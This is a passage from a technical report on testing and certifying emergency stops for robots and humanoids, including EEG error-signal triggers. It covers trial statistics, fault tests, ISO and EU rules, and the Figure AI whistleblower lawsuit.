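Finally, neither use relies on the first signal alone. *Verifying 4D gated radiotherapy using time-integrated electronic portal imaging* points out that the abdomen can move out of step with the tumour. Hospitals therefore use imaging to compare the marker's movement with the tumour's before treatment, and they may check the tumour's position again on later days. Small markers implanted near the tumour can make it easier to see, but inserting them through the chest wall risks a collapsed lung.

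In the car, the driver's response to the warning is the second check. Suppose a camera wrongly flags an attentive driver ten times an hour and the driver responds to 999 of 1,000 warnings. In 100 hours of driving, the car would stop needlessly about once, compared with 1,000 times if it relied on the camera alone. The timing of the warnings therefore matters. In September 2025, France proposed that manufacturers provide an objective way to determine when the emergency function begins, so that assessors can judge the warnings against that starting point (summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R79*, 2025).

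A robot could use the same sequence. After a possible ErrP, it would slow down and sound a tone, then stop unless the supervisor pressed a "continue" button within three seconds. With 83 false alarms an hour, the supervisor would soon press the button without looking. They would have more reason to check the robot first if there were only one or two an hour, which might be possible if the decoder analyzed only moments when the robot could have made a mistake. The sequence suits a robot that may be about to drill in the wrong place, but three seconds is too long to wait when someone's hand is already in the robot's path.

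## Testing an interrupt system and getting it approved

The designer has to test an interrupt on the finished robot, because the robot's load, its software and the floor under it all affect how it stops. Tests can prove more about some triggers than others. A machine can press a stop button thousands of times overnight, but each test of a brain-signal decoder needs a person to notice an error.

### What to measure and what counts as a failure

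The designer should write down the stopping limits before the first test. In the earlier example, a robot moving at 1.5 m/s brakes at 2 m/s² after a channel delay of up to 0.1 seconds. It should stop within 0.85 seconds and 0.71 metres after someone presses the button. A single run of 0.8 metres is a failure even if the average is 0.6, because in that run the robot would have hit a person standing 0.75 metres away.

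Each test should record when the trigger occurred, when the robot began to brake, when and where it came to rest, what happened to the load and whether the stop latched. If the robot could touch someone, the test should also measure the contact force. An external camera or sensor should measure the times and distances, since the robot's log may end when its computer stops.

A robot fails a test if it stops too late, drops its load, falls over, moves before someone has reset and started it, or replaces a safer response with a less safe one. It also fails if it stops correctly but doesn't report a fault. A robot with one broken stop channel can still stop through the other, but if it goes back to work in that state, the next fault may leave it with no working stop channel.

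### The tests in order

The tester first tries one trigger at a time, at low speed and with nobody nearby. The tests are then repeated at full speed with the heaviest permitted load, because gentle tests can give misleading results. Fraunhofer IPA's *Leitfaden Sicherheit Humanoider Roboter* (2025), a safety guide from a German research institute, reports impact forces for the Unitree G1, a 35 kg humanoid. When the robot swung its hand down about 30 centimetres in 0.7 seconds, it hit a sensor with a force of about 190 newtons. The same movement in half the time produced about 500 newtons.

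The next test is a stop at the worst moment of the task, such as the middle of a humanoid's step or when a patient is half off the bed during a transfer. Timing also matters in the software. In the earlier example of priority inversion, a stop is delayed only if it arrives during the 2 milliseconds in which a logging program holds a lock. If the logger takes the lock once a second, a press at a random time has a 0.2% chance of falling in that window, and the tester would need about 1,500 presses for a 95% chance of hitting it at least once. A test program that sends a stop whenever the logger takes the lock can hit it every time.

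The tester then combines triggers in pairs. Six triggers make 15 pairs, or 30 tests if the tester tries each pair in both orders. The second trigger should sometimes arrive while the robot is still responding to the first, for instance when a humanoid loses its radio link as it sits down.

After that, the tester creates faults while the robot is moving:

| Fault | How to create it | What should happen |
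|---|---|---|
| Broken wire | Open each channel of the button circuit in turn | The robot stops and will not restart until someone repairs the wire |
| Dead transmitter battery | Remove the battery | The robot stops by the heartbeat deadline |
| Dead robot battery | Disconnect it at full speed | The robot reaches its last fallback, such as spring brakes |
| Lost link | Shield the transmitter | The robot stops by the heartbeat deadline |
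| Frozen main computer | Suspend the control program without closing it | The safety controller stops the robot |

Closing the control program in a test cannot replace freezing it, because the operating system may clean up after a closed program and notify other programs, while a frozen program can leave its last command in effect.

Every test ends with a restart. The tester releases the button, then presses reset, and the robot should stay still after each step. During the stop, the tester can also put a foam block in the robot's old path. If the robot hits the block after the start command, it is probably still following its plan from before the stop.

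Finally, the robot should do its normal work for long enough to show how often it stops needlessly. In the earlier example, at least half of the decoder's stops would be genuine only if it raised no more than one false alarm in about 11 hours. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about three times as long, or about 34 hours of work without a false alarm. The same multiple applies when testing for missed stops.

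### What 300 successful trials show

If a stop fails with probability *p*, the chance that it works in all of *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A stop with a 1% failure rate would work in all of 300 trials about 5% of the time, so 300 trials without a failure show, at 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 1%. For *n* trials without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*.

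| Trials without a failure | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A test can continue after one failure, but showing a failure rate below 1% then takes more trials, about 475 in total. Repeating batches of 300 trials until one has no failures provides much weaker evidence, because a stop with a 1% failure rate has an even chance of producing a clean batch within 14 attempts. If engineers repair or change the stop, the count starts again from zero.

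The trials also have to be independent and resemble real use. Three hundred presses in one afternoon all test the stop with the same robot, floor and temperature, so they provide little evidence of how it would work on a wet ramp on a cold morning. Each trial of a humanoid's controlled descent may also end in a damaging fall.

### Why a decoder needs trials with people

Proving a stop circuit's performance level by running the robot and counting failures would take too long. Level d requires fewer than 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures an hour, and to show that, a robot would have to run for about three million hours, or 342 years, without a dangerous failure.

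Engineers use component data instead. For parts that wear out with use, ISO 13849-1 works with the B10d value, the number of operations after which 10% of the parts have failed dangerously. The average time to a dangerous failure is

B10d / (0.1 × operations per year).

A button with a B10d of 100,000 that people press ten times a day would last 274 years on average before failing dangerously. A test rig that presses it once a second reaches 100,000 presses in 28 hours. The engineer then works through the ways each part can fail, such as a broken wire or a welded contact, and checks that the circuit still stops the robot. Tests on the finished robot mainly confirm that the circuit matches its design.

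A trained decoder has to be tested on people who are wearing the electrodes when they notice an error. Its misses come from differences between people, days and situations, which nobody can list the way an engineer lists the faults of a relay.

Rejecting a poor decoder takes far fewer trials than accepting a good one. A decoder that misses 30% of errors has less than a 3% chance of detecting ten in a row, so ten staged errors will usually expose it. Showing that a decoder meets even the lowest grade in IEC 61508, fewer than one failure in ten demands, takes about 30 detections in a row, and showing a miss rate below 1% takes 300.

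How long a test takes depends on how rare the errors are. At the pace of the experiment by Lopes-Dias and colleagues, about one error every half minute, 300 errors take under three hours. But people who expect errors that often may respond differently from a supervisor who sees one per shift. At one error per eight-hour shift, 300 errors take 300 shifts, and 3,000 would occupy one person for more than 13 years. Staging one error an hour reduces the 300 shifts to 38, probably the most a manufacturer could justify for a first serious trial.

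Repeated trials on the same person add less evidence than they appear to. Suppose ten people each experience 30 errors, and the results from one person have a correlation of 0.2. The 300 trials then carry about as much information as

300 / (1 + 29 × 0.2) ≈ 44

independent ones, so even a perfect score would only show a miss rate below about 7%. More people help more than longer sessions. They are also needed to find out how many users have no usable signal. If all of 60 volunteers have one, as many as 5% of future users might still lack it.

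A manufacturer that retrains the decoder needs new trials. It can first replay old recordings through the new version to catch obvious mistakes, but the people in the recordings cannot react to what the robot does differently.

### Robot standards, published and in draft

Standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding, but following them is the usual way to show that a machine is safe. As of October 2026, the main one for industrial robots is the 2025 edition of ISO 10218.

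Its second part, on complete installations, contains force limits, which matter when a robot touches someone before it has stopped. Fraunhofer IPA lists the part's pain thresholds for contact that does not trap the person: 220 newtons for the abdomen, 280 for the hand and fingers, and 440 for the thigh and knee. When the G1 walked into the sensor at roughly 1 m/s, it hit with up to about 530 newtons. The G1 is small, so a heavier humanoid that fails to stop could do much more harm.

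Existing standards do not fully cover humanoids. ISO 13482, the standard for service robots, does not cover industrial sites, according to BSI's *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability*. A new standard for industrial mobile robots, ISO 26058-1, will not cover humanoids either, because its working draft excludes actively balancing machines.

ISO 25785-1 is meant to fill this gap. ISO's *Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* listed it in June 2026 as a committee draft under consultation, so its requirements can still change. *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, by Novanta, a supplier that takes part in the working group, says work began in July 2025 and gives a three-year timeline. Fraunhofer IPA also expects publication in 2028. DIN, the German standards body, has already planned a European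 version, according to its *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability*.

ISO limits the draft to workplaces that exclude or restrict public access, which leaves out homes and probably an exhibition stand like the one in Beijing. The draft also excludes exoskeletons, where biosignal triggers might be most useful, and robots that travel solely under an operator's control. A separate Part 2, still to come, will cover installing these robots for a particular job.

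Until then, a manufacturer can borrow requirements from other standards, but Fraunhofer IPA advises that it must document which ones it adopts. The institute also recommends that everyone near a humanoid be able to reach a stop in an emergency. This is easy to test by timing how long people at each workstation take to reach one.

### European law on machinery and AI

The EU's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) applies from 20 January 2027. Until then, manufacturers follow the 2006 Machinery Directive. Both generally require an emergency stop, with an exemption like the one in ISO 13850. To use the exemption, a humanoid manufacturer would have to show that a controlled descent was no better than having no stop.

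For autonomous mobile machines, the Regulation adds a supervisory function that lets a supervisor stop or start the machine remotely, or send it to a safe position. The supervisor must be able to see the machine's working area, directly or indirectly. After an emergency stop, it is still safer to leave the reset to a person beside the robot.

The Regulation requires a manufacturer to involve an outside assessor for safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure safety functions. A manufacturer could argue that a decoder whose settings are fixed before sale does not evolve. Settling that question with the assessor early would be wise, because the answer affects the cost and length of the approval.

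Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. The article gives no stopping time, stop category or failure rate, so a robot designer still needs the machinery standards for those.

Amendments that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the EU AI Act's high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU safety legislation. Robot manufacturers should check how the amended Act treats machinery, because the Machinery Regulation has its own requirements for learned safety functions.

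### When a biosignal trigger is a medical device

Whether an EEG cap counts as a medical device depends largely on the manufacturer's intended purpose, even if the electrodes and software are identical. The EU's Medical Device Regulation covers products intended to diagnose, monitor or treat disease, or to compensate for a disability. A cap that lets healthy warehouse staff slow a robot would normally fall outside it. The same cap would probably be a medical device if the manufacturer sold it to people with paralysis for stopping an assistive arm, or to anyone for detecting seizures.

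The Regulation also covers some products with no medical purpose, such as equipment that stimulates the brain through the skull, but a cap that only records brain signals does not do this. Under United States law, it similarly matters whether a product is intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, or to affect how the body works.

A disclaimer in the manual may not be enough, because European regulators also consider sales material when they determine a device's intended purpose. If the device counts as medical, it needs a clinical evaluation, so the trials should include the people who will use it, some of whom may have no usable signal.

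### The missing acceptance test

EEG-triggered stops appear to have no standard acceptance test. The rules described here do not specify how many people must take part, how rare the errors should be, how many misses are acceptable or how the robot should respond to a loose electrode. A claim that such a stop is "certified" could therefore mean only that the headset is electrically safe or that a relay is reliable, neither of which shows how often the decoder detects an emergency.

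ISO 13850 covers deliberate stops, so it does not help with an error-related potential (ErrP), which is involuntary. The practical route is to leave the biosignal out of the safety case. The manufacturer shows that the robot is safe enough without it, then proves by analysis and fault tests that the decoder cannot cancel or delay any other stop. This needs far fewer trials with people, but the manufacturer cannot use the decoder to justify a higher speed or a smaller gap between robot and worker.

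There is no standard test of humanoids' balance either. Prather and Keller suggest that ASTM take the lead on test methods for humanoids, IEEE on performance measures and ISO on safety limits.

### The lawsuit against Figure AI

Robert Gruendel, former head of product safety at the American humanoid manufacturer Figure AI, sued the company in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). The lawsuit concerns safety testing inside the company at a time when the standards are unfinished. His allegations remain unproven, and the company denies them.

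Gizmodo's *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About Allegedly Dangerous Robots* quotes the complaint at length. Gruendel says that when he arrived, Figure had no formal safety procedures, incident reporting or risk assessment for its robots. He says a robot in impact tests in July 2025 produced forces twenty times the threshold of pain and, by his calculation, more than twice what it takes to fracture an adult skull. He also describes a malfunctioning robot that punched a refrigerator beside an employee and left a quarter-inch (six-millimetre) deep gash in the refrigerator's steel door.

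Gruendel then pressed for an emergency stop to protect employees who worked near the robots. According to Gizmodo's account of the complaint, the company cooperated at first and then largely abandoned the effort. DDG's *Safety of Humanoid Robots and Whistleblower Protections* (2025), a law firm's note, reports that he recommended keeping a certified emergency stop and objected when the certification work ended. Mike Kalil's *‘Skull-Cracking Force’*, a blog post, lists the removal of the emergency stop's certification among the claims. It is unclear from these accounts whether the robots had no emergency stop or had one that nobody outside the company had checked.

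Figure dismissed Gruendel on 2 September 2025. By his account, the company cited a change in business direction. A spokesperson later said the company had dismissed him for poor performance and would discredit his "falsehoods" in court (also reported in Thubron, *AI robots with the power to crush skulls?*). Gruendel says he had received a raise and praise for his work that summer. DDG explains that one of the California laws he relies on presumes retaliation if an employer dismisses someone within 90 days of a protected complaint, though the employer can rebut this.

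Gruendel is seeking damages and a jury trial. Figure had not filed a response in court when Mike Kalil wrote about the case, and none of these accounts reports a ruling. A ruling in Gruendel's favor would not necessarily settle whether the robots were dangerous, because a retaliation claim depends on why the company dismissed him and whether he reasonably believed what he reported.

Fraunhofer IPA's measurements on a much smaller humanoid make the force figures plausible for a large one moving fast, but do not confirm them. If the refrigerator incident happened as Gruendel describes, the right response would have been to record it as a near miss, keep people out of the robot's reach, and repeat the same movement with someone pressing the stop.
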